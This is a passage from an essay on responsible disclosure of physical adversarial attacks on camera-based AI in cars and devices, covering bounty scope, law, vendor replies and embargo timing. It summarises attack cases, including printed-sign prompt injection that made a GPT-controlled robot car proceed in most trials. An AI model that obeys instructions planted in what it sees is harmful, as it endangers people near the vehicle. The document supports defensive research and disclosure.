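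Google's second reason is that it pays only the first person to report a bug, and it cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. The same problem arises with road signs, because two finders may compute different patterns that make the same car misread the same sign, and there is no faulty line of code to compare. A vendor could treat two reports as duplicates if they cause the same wrong behaviour by the same means in the same software release. That would sometimes deny payment for a real discovery, but partial payments would help. Tesla pays a reduced amount for flaws that its own staff have found but not yet fixed, and Microsoft may pay for a duplicate that adds new information.

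Google also argues that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible. The same is probably true of sticker patterns. But prompt injections have endless variants too, and Google accepts reports of them. A vendor facing endless variants has good reason to limit its spending, for instance by paying once per behaviour in each release, but not to leave the first report unread. A carmaker can also change the product around the model, for instance by adding a check against a map, which may stop many patterns at once.

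The practical problem that Brown and Jaycox describe is more serious. When Google's staff cannot reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, even a hundred attempts have a good chance of showing nothing:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the failure happens half the time, there is only about a 3% chance that it won't appear in five attempts. Requiring a minimum success rate therefore saves the vendor's staff a lot of work. This matters more for a road sign than for a chatbot, because each attempt with a road sign takes a car, a driver and a stretch of road.

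OpenAI excludes model issues from its security bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". For stickers, this is largely true of the model, since retraining against one pattern leaves others, but it is less true of the product. Microsoft patched Windows Hello, and Apple released improved Face ID models. Few vendors rely on this argument. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, two vendors excluded AI flaws because they could not patch them, while eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven cited expected behaviour and five cited poor reproducibility. A finder can answer all three of these more common objections by testing the actual product.

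OpenAI has since partly changed its original position. In its safety bounty, it will consider unlisted flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A carmaker should not copy this condition, because the finder knows that the car misread the sign, but only the carmaker knows whether a map or another camera could correct the error.

### A model scope clause

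The clause below would let a vendor accept reports of physical attacks without promising to pay for every misread sign. It includes a repeatability threshold, an idea taken from OpenAI, and requires that the attack affect the product.

> The vendor accepts reports that someone can make the product misread its surroundings by changing objects, light or sound, without altering the device. To qualify for payment, a report must show the effect on a released product. The error must change what the product does or tells its user, and be one that could injure someone or let in a person the product should keep out. The effect must occur in at least 5 of 10 separate trials with the change and in at most 1 of 10 without it, though for a product that checks identity, 5 successes in 20 attempts are enough. It must also be a mistake that a careful person with the same view would not make. The vendor pays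 for the first report of each wrong behaviour, by each means, in each release. It also reads reports that do not meet these conditions and passes them to its safety engineers, but does not pay for them. The safe harbour applies whether or not the vendor pays, if the finder tests with permission and exposes no member of the public to danger.

A trial means a complete approach to the sign, not a video frame, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. Suppose a car misreads 5% of clean signs. The chance that it misreads at least 5 in 10 approaches without any attack is

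$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.00006,$$

or about 1 in 16,000. An attack that really works 70% of the time reaches the threshold in 95% of such tests. One that works exactly half the time reaches it in 62%, so an honest finder with a moderately reliable attack may need to run the test again.

A threshold of one half would be far too high for a lock, because an impostor can try several times. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported that Android's top security class allows up to 7% of spoofing attempts to succeed. At that limit, an impostor has a 30% chance of getting in over five independent tries. A lock exactly at the limit would accept 5 or more of 20 fakes only about 1% of the time, so accepting that many is good evidence that a lock exceeds the limit.

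The attack by Wang, Xie and colleagues, which hid a stop sign from a commercial car in all three runs, is a borderline case. If the car normally shows stop signs to the driver, the attack changes the information the driver gets and so meets the second condition. Three runs are too few to meet the third. They are strong evidence that the attack works, since a car that misses 5% of clean signs would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries. The evidence for how often it works is weaker, because an attack with a 40% success rate would also succeed three times in a row in 6% of tests. The carmaker should read the report and do the remaining seven runs itself, since it has the cars and a test track.

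Suppose that a poster makes a car brake hard on a fast road in 3 of 10 approaches, and that the car never does so without the poster. The draft clause's third condition is too strict here, because it would deny payment even though 2,000 such cars passing each day would make about 600 sudden stops. Even if the car braked for no reason in one approach in 1,000, the chance of three or more stops in ten approaches would be about 1 in 8 million, so the finder has already shown that the effect is real.

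The third condition should therefore also accept an attack that succeeds in 3 of 10 trials if the effect could cause serious injury. The payment can still depend on reliability. Google's abuse programme sets rewards by combining probability with impact, and pays $1,337 for an attack with low probability and high impact.

### Whether fooling a sensor is hacking

A finder in the United States also has to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which penalises unauthorised access to a computer. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the Act also covers fooling a machine without breaking into it. Three of the paper's five authors had taken part in the stop sign research. The paper applies the Act to hypothetical cases based on real events and research, and finds the answer unclear.

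The argument for calling it hacking is that a camera feeds a computer, so somebody who alters a sign is deliberately sending that computer misleading information. The Act covers sending information to intentionally damage a computer as well as breaking into one, and it defines damage to include impairing a system's integrity. Courts have also interpreted the Act broadly, as Calo and colleagues point out. The argument against calling it hacking is that the person with the stickers passes no barrier and uses no password, and the carmaker built the camera to take in whatever is on the street.

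Boing Boing's *Danger Will Robinson* (2018) quotes a comparison from the essay that shows how far the broad reading could go. A company founder defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car, and a shoplifter wears make-up to defeat a shop's face recognition. The founder causes physical harm and has no right to alter the sign, while the shoplifter causes a financial loss but has a right to wear make-up. Both have arguably tricked a computer by sending it false information, so the two cases look much the same under the Act.

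On that reasoning, people who wear the same make-up only to avoid surveillance might be at risk too. Calo and colleagues want the law to tolerate such reasonable measures while punishing people who endanger others, but doubt that courts can easily draw the line. They also fear that researchers who can't tell whether a test is legal won't carry it out. They ask the government to clarify what the Act forbids and to exempt research that aims to improve systems or hold their makers to account.

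The law has since become somewhat more favourable to finders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. Somebody who puts stickers on a sign enters no part of a car's computer, but the decision does not settle whether misleading the car's camera counts as damage. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, but companies can still sue.

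*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 expert workshop. Most participants saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. They also found it hard to say what counts as an attack, since people may wear sunglasses partly to make face recognition harder. Much of what Calo and colleagues want is compatible with this cautious view, because prosecutors can clarify how they apply a law without Congress rewriting it.

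Most sticker research probably carries greater legal risks than the CFAA. A finder who tests their own car against their own sign on a closed track can authorise the test themselves. One who alters a public road sign may break ordinary traffic or property laws and could cause a crash, regardless of whether a court would consider it hacking.

### What a safe harbour covers

A vendor's promise not to sue a finder or call the police does not bind prosecutors, the road authority or other drivers.

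In *Product Security* (undated), Tesla makes unusually specific promises to researchers who register themselves and their vehicle in advance. If they follow the rules, Tesla treats their access to the car's computer as authorised under the CFAA. It also promises not to bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted software. But Tesla limits the research to "security mechanisms" in listed components and forbids researchers to "expose others to an unsafe condition".

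These terms clearly protect a registered finder who breaks into the infotainment computer, but they may not protect one who puts tape on a test track, because a lane detector is hardly a security mechanism. An older version of Tesla's bounty terms, which Bugcrowd labelled "partial safe harbor", did not limit research to security mechanisms. Tesla then accepted tests on any of its hardware that the finder owned or had permission to test.

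OpenAI's security bounty extends its safe harbour to research on model issues but excludes those issues from ordinary rewards. Its terms require finders to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days. Robovision's authorisation probably covers optical attacks too, but a finder has to infer this from the absence of a ban, and one explicit sentence would remove the doubt.

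Safe-harbour clauses are more common in policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and 18% of the rest. Their sample had no category for cars or cameras, so the higher figure may not apply to those products. If the published terms do not cover a planned test, the safest course is to ask the vendor for written permission first. Tesla already has a registration procedure that it could extend to tests on a closed track.

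## Telling the vendor: cases and replies

A finder who reports a physical attack on a real product may get a patch, thanks, an objection or no answer. Few such exchanges are public, but two early ones, both involving Teslas, contain most of the arguments vendors have used since.

### Road stickers and a Tesla, 2019

Keen Lab's report to Tesla covered both an ordinary security flaw and attacks through the car's surroundings. The lab had found a way to control the steering remotely. It had also interfered with the automatic wipers and put stickers on the ground at an intersection. Autopilot treated the stickers as a continuation of the lane, and the car crossed the intersection into the oncoming lane.

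Tesla treated these findings differently, according to FreightWaves. The company called the steering flaw the "primary vulnerability" and had fixed it with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before it heard from Keen Lab. A spokesperson said that all the other findings relied on an environment that somebody had "artificially altered", and that the stickers were "not a realistic concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. FreightWaves gives no date for the lab's report and mentions no change to the lane keeping.

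The point about an altered environment proves little, since every attacker alters something. The point about the driver is stronger, but Tesla did not rely on the driver to handle the steering flaw. A driver may, however, be less able to counter a remote attacker than to correct a lane-keeping error.

Enrique Dans, a business school professor, made a better argument for Tesla in comments to FreightWaves. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and thought it would be "extremely difficult to set a proper limit" for such interference. Comparison with a careful human driver gives a workable limit, even though a carmaker can't answer for everything people might put on a road. It would be easy to test whether people also mistake the stickers for a lane line. Keen Lab wrote of "potential product defects", which is closer to the language of safety engineers than to that of a bug report.

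### A strip of tape and two vendors, 2020

In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee started with patterns it had computed against its own sign classifier. Four stickers on a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the limit as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop, but a single two-inch strip of black tape was still enough to cause it.

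The error mattered because Tesla's cruise control could adopt the limit the camera had read. The car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee did not measure that increase; 50 mph is the difference between the two limits. The effect also seemed to depend on how the driver had switched on the cruise control.

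McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020. It calls this 90 days' notice, although Tesla had 145 days and Mobileye 139. Both companies were interested and grateful, but neither mentioned any plan to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera could handle signs altered with tape. McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera, which read the sign correctly, but the test was very limited.

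Mobileye was less accommodating in public. It told Bloomberg that such a change could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). According to MIT Technology Review, the company doesn't consider tricking the camera to be an attack. Tesla did not respond to either reporter, but it had acknowledged McAfee's findings and said it would not fix the problems in that generation of hardware.

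Somebody could have checked Mobileye's claim about human drivers by showing the sign to a few dozen of them. McAfee writes that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a person who took it for a genuine 85 would not have noticed an alteration either. A driver would also have good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road.

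A fix in the next generation of hardware does not protect people who own the old one. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told MIT Technology Review that a sizable number of Teslas still had the vulnerable hardware and that their owners could not upgrade it. Tesla might have reduced the danger without a new camera, for instance by requiring the driver to confirm before the cruise control adopted a much higher speed limit.

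### An agreement with four carmakers, 2025

Wang and colleagues tested four commercial cars and found that 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. They clearly state that they told all four makers about the results, including the maker of the car that missed a stop sign. They ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, with nobody else present, and kept the patterns out of sight of public roads.

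Wang and colleagues tested four cars but do not say which. They list five models from 2023 and 2024, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, that include the four. They agreed with the companies during disclosure to keep the test cars anonymous, so at least some of the companies must have replied. They do not report what the companies thought of the attack or whether any changed its software.

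Anonymity may have made the carmakers more willing to talk, but it also prevents owners of the five models from finding out whether theirs is the one that fails to detect a stop sign with stickers on it. The stakes are modest here because the team judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not by whether it stopped.

UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers on signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and quoted a team member on the number of Waymo rides and Teslas on the road, but left out the 28 failures. A carmaker could fairly call the announcement exaggerated and cite the team's own paper as evidence.

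### Heat, written commands, stripes and pulsed light

Thermal cameras help vehicles find pedestrians in darkness and fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three such cameras and found that heat created false obstacles in up to 91% of trials. Some of these obstacles stayed in the picture for minutes after the attack ended. In drives at up to 40 km/h, a heat source also made the system miss pedestrians in up to 100% of cases. The team used a small heat source half a metre to five metres from the camera, so these figures apply to an attacker who gets close.

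One member of the team worked at Toyota InfoTech Labs, which also helped to fund the research, so part of a carmaker's group knew of the findings without a report. The team designed three corrections to the cameras' signal processing. In tests, one cut the loss in a standard accuracy score from 50% to 4%. A report that includes such a correction gives the vendor something much closer to a patch than advice to retrain a model would be.

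Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs with readable commands to attack robots in which a large model interprets the camera image and decides in words what to do. One test used a small robot car in a hallway, controlled by one of OpenAI's GPT models. When a printed sign told the car to proceed, the model chose to do so in 87.76% of trials with the sign on another vehicle and 92.5% with the sign elsewhere, compared with 4.28% without a sign. With InternVL, an openly available model, the sign raised the rate from 17.4% to 54% on another vehicle and 42% elsewhere. The GPT model's output included a warning that driving forward might cause a collision, but then treated the sign as an indication that it was safe. On images of real streets, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research system for driving.

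The model reads the sign correctly and then obeys it, so the attack is a form of prompt injection and not, strictly speaking, a perceptual error. That may help a finder, because OpenAI's safety bounty covers some prompt injections against AI agents, though a research robot may not count as an agent.

Mobileye also commented on this attack, although the team had not tested its products. When Ismail (2026) asked about it for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, a Mobileye representative called the attack "hypothetical" and said "we don't see it as an issue", because it would matter only to a system that relied on a single such model for all its sensing and control.

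Stereo cameras judge distance by comparing pictures from two lenses, and repeated patterns such as stripes can mislead the comparison. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to make a ZED2 camera misjudge obstacles as up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. They also tested Intel's RealSense D435. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving program.

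The same error can occur without an attacker when, for example, a fence has stripes. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, therefore calls it a safety problem in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A finder in this position can write to the vendor's safety engineers without first convincing anyone that attackers exist.

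Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR), which merges short and long exposures taken in quick succession to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. The method assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsing light at eight cameras to break that assumption. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames met the team's threshold for extreme darkening. A Wyze security camera went into its low-visibility mode in all 10 attack trials, but never under a steady light or one that flashed at random frequencies.

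The team also tried the light on a parked car with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software. The device normally displayed a green path, or a red one if there was an object ahead. With the light three metres in front of it, the device displayed neither path. Domeke and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the car would have hit anything.

Some of these teams wrote little about notifying vendors. Domeke and colleagues state in their ethics section that they did not interfere with traffic or private property and that the pedestrians they filmed had consented, but not whether they told Apple, Wyze or the maker of the comma 3X. Burbano and colleagues end with a section on their use of language models and computing power, but include none there on ethics or notice to vendors. They tested research systems, so they had no carmaker to notify, but the GPT model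 does have a vendor. The University of Florida's account of the stripes also has no mention of notice to the camera makers. The teams may have told vendors without reporting it, but in that case other companies with similar cameras cannot learn from the replies.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the team tested | Main result | Who knew before publication | Answer and known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
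| Keen Lab, road stickers (2019) | A Tesla on Autopilot at an intersection | The car entered the oncoming lane | Tesla, date not public | "Not a realistic concern"; no award; no known change |
| McAfee, tape on a sign (2020) | Two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras | The cameras read 35 as 85 | Tesla from 27 September 2019, Mobileye from 3 October | Thanks from both; no fix for existing cameras; a newer camera passed a limited test |
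| Wang and colleagues, patterns on signs (2025) | Four consumer cars at 5 mph | 2 of 30 combinations worked, each in three of three runs | All four makers, date not public | Agreement on anonymity; no known change |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, heat (2026) | Three thermal cameras, at up to 40 km/h | Up to 100% of pedestrians missed, up to 91% success with false obstacles | Toyota InfoTech Labs, as a participant | None known |
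| Burbano and colleagues, written commands (2025) | A small robot car controlled by a GPT model | The robot obeyed in 88% to 93% of trials | Not known | Mobileye, asked by a reporter: not "an issue" |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, stripes (2026) | Two stereo cameras | Obstacles up to 20 m too far or 12 m too close | Not known | None known |
| Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light (2026) | Eight cameras, and a parked car | Extreme darkening in half of an iPhone's frames | Not known | None known |

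### Five kinds of reply

The clearest example of a vendor accepting a report and fixing the problem is still Microsoft's patch for the infrared videos that fooled Windows Hello. None of the attacks in the table led to a fix that the vendor has publicly linked to the finder's report. Tesla's steering updates don't count because they repaired a software flaw and came before Keen Lab's report.

*Accepted without a fix.* Tesla and Mobileye both gave McAfee this reply about the existing cameras. It is still useful because the finder learns that the result is sound and, once the reply is public, owners learn that they will have to protect themselves.

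Tesla called the road-sticker attack unrealistic. Mobileye said something similar about written commands, but it was answering a reporter's question about someone else's system.

Some vendors reply that the attack falls outside the product's responsibility. Mobileye told reporters that its camera only assists a human driver, and Tesla's reply about phantoms similarly referred to a fully attentive driver.

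*No answer* may well be the most common result, but none of the cases here contains a confirmed example. Tesla ignored two reporters' questions about the tape, but it had answered McAfee. If a paper records no reply, the vendor may not have answered, or the team may have left the reply out or never written to the vendor.

A vendor can give several of these answers at once. Mobileye thanked McAfee, pointed to a better camera, denied in public that there had been an attack and added that people would have made the same mistake. These positions are consistent, because improving a product doesn't amount to admitting a fault, but anyone who read only the press statement would conclude that McAfee had wasted its time.

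The labels also overlap. Tesla called the road-sticker attack unrealistic because a driver can take over, but that reason is about who is responsible. Identifying the factual claim a reply depends on helps a finder more than labeling the reply, because factual claims can often be tested.

### How far "unrealistic" holds up

Adversarial attacks have worked on real cars, so a vendor that calls an attack unrealistic is being too sweeping if it means that such attacks never do. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and Keen Lab and McAfee both got their results on Teslas.

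The measurements by Wang and colleagues do give vendors a reason to distrust laboratory figures. In the original papers, the three attacks succeeded against unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average, but against the commercial cars the average was 6.67%. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had a rate of only 18.9%. A carmaker can therefore reasonably ask for a test on its own product. Once a finder has run that test, as Keen Lab and McAfee had, the carmaker can no longer object that the attack works only in a laboratory.

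Nor do the 28 failures show that the cars are safe. Each combination had only three runs, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about a third of such tests ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). Together, the failures do set a limit. If the 84 runs were independent and the attacks worked 3.5% of the time, the chance of seeing no success at all would be

$$(1 - 0.035)^{84} \approx 0.05.$$

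The average success rate over these combinations is therefore probably below 3.5%, but one combination could still work fairly often. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by the five brands on the team's list, one of which the team may not have tested.

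The test conditions matter too. A car has seven times as long to notice a sign at 5 mph as at 35 mph, and a car that remembers signs needs to detect one only once, so hiding a sign might be easier at normal speeds. Wang and colleagues also tested the commercial cars only with attacks that hide signs, not with attacks that plant false ones. In their calculations for six research models, which accounted for a car's memory, one published method hid a sign 12.4% of the time and planted one 64.2% of the time. A vendor should not cite the low rate for hiding signs in reply to a report about a false one.

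#### Whether anyone would do it

A vendor that calls an attack "unrealistic" may also mean that nobody would bother to carry it out. Povolny agreed with the vendors about this in 2020, telling Beene it was "quite improbable" that attackers would use such tricks before there were truly autonomous vehicles. He hoped the industry would have dealt with the flaws by then. By March 2025, according to UC Irvine, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 autonomous rides a week. There is no evidence that the tape would fool a Waymo, but a vendor that closed a report in 2020 because no attacker had a motive now has reason to reopen it.

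The answer also depends on the product. In the experiments with pulsed light, the effect on the iPhone's brightness fell by about four fifths as the distance grew from two metres to eight. It fell by about nine tenths when the ambient light rose from complete darkness to 27 lux, roughly the level of a dim room. A carmaker could reasonably doubt that anyone will stand three metres in front of a moving car with a lamp. The maker of a security camera has much less reason for doubt, because an intruder can walk up to a fixed camera at night.

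#### Whether something else would prevent harm

Tesla relied on the driver to intervene, a safeguard that driverless taxis lack. The driver in McAfee's test braked in time, but knew what was coming, and a car that speeds up gives more warning than one that steers towards oncoming traffic.

Mobileye relied on other sensors and on maps, in 2020 and again in 2026. One of its examples, which Ismail describes, is a majority vote between a camera, a radar and a lidar on whether to brake. Suppose an attacker fools the camera every time, while the radar and the lidar each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently of each other. The vote then goes wrong only if at least one of the other two sensors also fails:

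$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02.$$

The attacker's success rate drops from 100% to 2%, so this is a serious answer. It helps less with lane markings and the content of signs, which radar and lidar may be unable to read, as Domeke and colleagues point out. For signs, Mobileye also uses information from other cars and gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers ignored. That would help against a planted sign, though it could delay the response to a real temporary one.

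The vote assumes that the attack affects only one sensor. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes a reshaped traffic cone that the camera and lidar models of Baidu's Apollo driving system both failed to detect. In 100 simulated runs, the car hit the altered cone every time and never hit a normal one. The crashes were only simulated, and the physical tests, which used a miniature road and a lidar on a real vehicle, checked only detection. In the thermal study, accuracy also fell by 45% in models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras. Extra sensors make an attack harder, but a vendor that relies on them should test them together instead of just listing them.

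A vendor can fairly answer "unrealistic" when the finder has only a laboratory result. When the finder has tested the vendor's own product, the vendor should instead say what would prevent the harm and how it knows.

### What the public record leaves out

Published cases overrepresent successful attacks, because a team whose stickers have no effect on a car has little to publish. Wang and colleagues are unusual in reporting mostly failures. Published cases may also leave out vendors' best responses. Mobileye forbids finders to publish the vulnerabilities they report, so the public may never hear of any it has accepted and repaired.

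Most of what is known about vendors' replies comes from finders and reporters. McAfee summarised in a couple of sentences what two companies had told it, and the companies may remember the exchange differently. Statements to the press are more direct evidence, but companies write them with customers in mind. Microsoft's public record for Windows Hello is more reliable evidence of a vendor's reply, because Microsoft itself confirmed the flaw and named the affected product.

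The share of companies that reply is a weak measure of how seriously an industry takes an attack. Suppose a team writes to 20 carmakers about a design they all use, and 12 answer. The reply rate is 60%, whether the 12 promised a fix or only confirmed receipt. The number of companies that reproduced the attack and the number that changed something would be more informative.

Outsiders also can't tell when a vendor fixes a problem without announcing it. Mobileye's newer camera resisted the tape, but that doesn't show that McAfee's report had any effect. Mobileye learned of the attack in October 2019, and the camera was already in a 2020 car, so the improvement may well have come first. A carmaker can also retrain a sign reader and include it in a routine update without telling anyone. The car that missed the stickered stop sign may have received such an update since the tests.

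A finder can sometimes detect a silent fix by keeping the altered sign and repeating the test after an update. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. Retesting only the two that worked, plus an unaltered sign for comparison, would take perhaps half an hour.

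## When to publish if there is no patch

A finder who has told the carmaker about the stickered stop sign still has to decide when to tell everyone else. For a buffer overflow, the finder normally waits until the patch is out or an announced date has passed. A carmaker may never have a complete patch for its sign reader, so waiting for one could mean never publishing.

### The argument for an embargo

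The case for keeping a flaw quiet for a while rests on four premises:

1. The vendor can fix the fault.
2. The fix can reach users in time.
3. Attackers do not know the method yet.
4. Users lose little by waiting.

If all of these hold, publishing at once helps attackers and hardly anyone else. Perceptual errors put some strain on every one of them.

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the code in place. A sign reader has no faulty line of code to remove, so the carmaker can only offer a mitigation unless it withdraws the feature. A mitigation can still justify an embargo, because what matters is whether the vendor can do something useful with the time. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, but it lists an embargo during which the vendor "develops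 a Fix or mitigation" as a common element of such policies.

Retraining the model against the reported pattern is useful, even if the attacker can later compute a new pattern. A second sensor may help more, but a carmaker can't easily add a lidar to cars it has already sold. An embargo that lasted until the next car came out would protect that car's buyers but leave the owners of existing cars uninformed.

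Vendors can often deliver updates easily. Flock Safety, an American maker of cameras that read number plates, updates its devices over the air without any action by its customers, and many carmakers can do the same. But a vendor cannot warn a million drivers in confidence, so if a warning is the only mitigation available, an embargo delays the mitigation too.

Researchers published the general method years ago, so attackers already know it. They usually lack a pattern that works on a particular product, as the mostly failed tests on commercial cars suggest. A simple attack has no such detail to withhold, since anyone who hears that a strip of tape can make a car read a 35 speed limit as 85 knows the whole method. A physical attack is also hard to keep secret once somebody uses it, because passers-by can photograph it.

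Users lose little by waiting for publication if the error occurs only under attack. But some errors also occur with no attacker present, as when a striped fence misleads a stereo camera, and each month of delay then leaves people exposed to accidents. Publication can also let users protect themselves. Owners of Windows Hello laptops, for example, could have turned on enhanced anti-spoofing if they had known of a reason to.

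An embargo makes the most sense when the attack is a computed pattern that defeats one product and has no natural counterpart, and the vendor can send out a retrained model. It makes the least sense for a simple trick against hardware that nobody can update.

### Notice and zero notification

Security researchers generally give the vendor notice and a deadline. In machine learning, the custom that Spring and colleagues described in 2020 was "zero notification", meaning that researchers publish an attack without first telling the people who develop or use the model. A minority of security researchers also work this way and defend it.

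Publishing without notifying anyone is reasonable for much of this research, because a team that fools a model it trained itself has no vendor to notify. This custom is harder to defend when the team has tested a commercial product. Spring and colleagues predicted a clash when someone posts an attack on a widely used product and it is assigned a CVE identifier overnight. They were unsure whether academics, who face pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait.

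They did see one encouraging example in OpenAI, which released its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months. The parallel is loose because OpenAI was holding back its own model and didn't need an answer from anyone else. Someone who discovers that stickers on a sign can fool a company's system depends on that company, which may not reply.

Rules have narrowed the gap, at least at security conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences, told authors in its 2024 call for papers that giving 45 to 90 days' notice before publication was consistent with their ethical obligations. But that guidance concerns vulnerabilities in deployed systems, so authors who do not consider a misread sign a vulnerability may conclude that it does not apply to them. Some papers on attacks against commercial products still do not mention notifying any vendor.

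Peer review usually takes months, so a team that writes to the vendor on the day it submits a paper can often give 90 days' notice without delaying publication. A team that wants to post its paper online the same day has to either delay posting or give up the advance notice.

### What 90 days of silence can achieve

A small calculation shows how the premises interact. All the numbers are invented.

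Suppose strangers carry out one successful attack a month while the method is secret, and would carry out ten a month once it is public. Public warnings let users avoid a fifth of those ten, which leaves eight. The vendor starts work when it receives the report and needs two months to deliver a mitigation that stops three quarters of the remaining attacks. If the finder publishes at once, the first year brings

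$$8 + 8 + 10 \times 2 = 36$$

successful attacks. If the finder reports at once but publishes after 90 days, it brings

$$1 + 1 + 0.25 + 9 \times 2 = 20.25.$$

The table varies the assumptions and adds the option of never publishing.

| Assumptions | Publish at once | After 90 days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| Attackers already know the method, so there are ten attacks a month from the start | 36 | 40.5 | 45 |
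| The vendor starts work only when the finder publishes | 36 | 33 | 12 |
| The vendor starts work only on publication, but its mitigation stops 95% of attacks | 20 | 21.8 | 12 |

When to publish depends most on what attackers already know. Waiting is worse than publishing if more than eight attacks a month occur before publication, because eight a month would still succeed once users had been warned.

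If a vendor ignores private reports, that alone does not reverse the answer on when to publish, because silence means three months at the secret rate of one attack instead of three months at the mitigated rate of two.

Publishing at once is better than waiting only if the vendor's mitigation brings the rate of attacks after publication below the rate while the method is secret. A 95% effective mitigation leaves 0.4 attacks a month, which is low enough to make publishing at once slightly better.

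The last column poses a problem for the view that finders should eventually publish, because silence leads to the fewest attacks in three of the four rows. In the bottom row, publishing at once does as well as silence only after about 25 months, although many cars stay on the road far longer than that.

However, a count of attacks leaves out most of the reasons for publishing. Without publication, buyers don't know to avoid the weak product, other vendors don't know to check their own, and regulators have nothing to investigate. Secrets also leak, so a finder who plans never to publish may still end up in the situation described in the second row of the table. And if the real rates are close to zero with or without publication, the differences in the table almost disappear, and the decision should rest on these other reasons.

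Ninety days is a sensible default delay before publishing an attack on a product that can receive updates. A finder could extend it if the vendor names a mitigation and a date, and shorten it if the same error also happens without an attacker. The lack of a complete fix is not a reason to extend it, because there may never be one.

### What to publish, and what to hold back

A finder can release parts of the work at different times: the fact that a problem exists, the measured results, the code, and a pattern that anyone could print.

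Owners and regulators need to know that the problem exists, and telling them is usually safe. Announcing a very simple attack can give away the method, but the finder can describe the consequence instead, such as "an altered speed limit sign can make this car accelerate". However, nobody can check such a vague statement, and a vendor can easily dismiss it.

Measured results answer that objection and give an attacker little practical help, beyond showing which product is weakest. Leaving out the product names, as Wang and colleagues did, withholds that information from attackers but also prevents owners from learning how vulnerable their products are.

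Whether to publish code is the hardest decision. Other researchers need the code to repeat experiments, and experiments in this field need repeating. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined seven papers on caps, T-shirts, spectacles and patches meant to fool recognition systems. Six tested their attack on between one and ten people, and the number for the seventh was unknown. Only one recorded the race of its volunteers. Withholding code also makes it harder to work out who is affected, as Spring and colleagues found with the adversarial T-shirt.

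Code that generates adversarial patterns can do more lasting damage than any one pattern, because an attacker can run it again after the vendor retrains its model. One compromise is to publish the code that measures success and share the code that generates patterns only with researchers who identify themselves. This compromise is uncomfortable because the finder chooses who may check the finding.

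The case for withholding a ready-made pattern is strong while the product remains exposed, because using the pattern takes no skill and other researchers can learn most of what they need without it. The case is weaker once the vendor has retrained the model, and it was never strong for an attack made of plain tape. Withholding the file may also achieve little if the paper includes a sharp photograph of the sign. The vendor should get the pattern with the first report, since its staff cannot reproduce the attack without it. Any other vendor whose product the pattern works against should get it too.

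Researchers can publish in stages. They can release the problem and the results when the notice period ends, then the code once a mitigation has reached most users or a second announced date has passed. They can release the printable file last, and only if other researchers still need it.

### What a good report contains

The vendor's staff have to recreate a scene, not just run a file, so a report on a physical attack needs more detail than a report on a crash:

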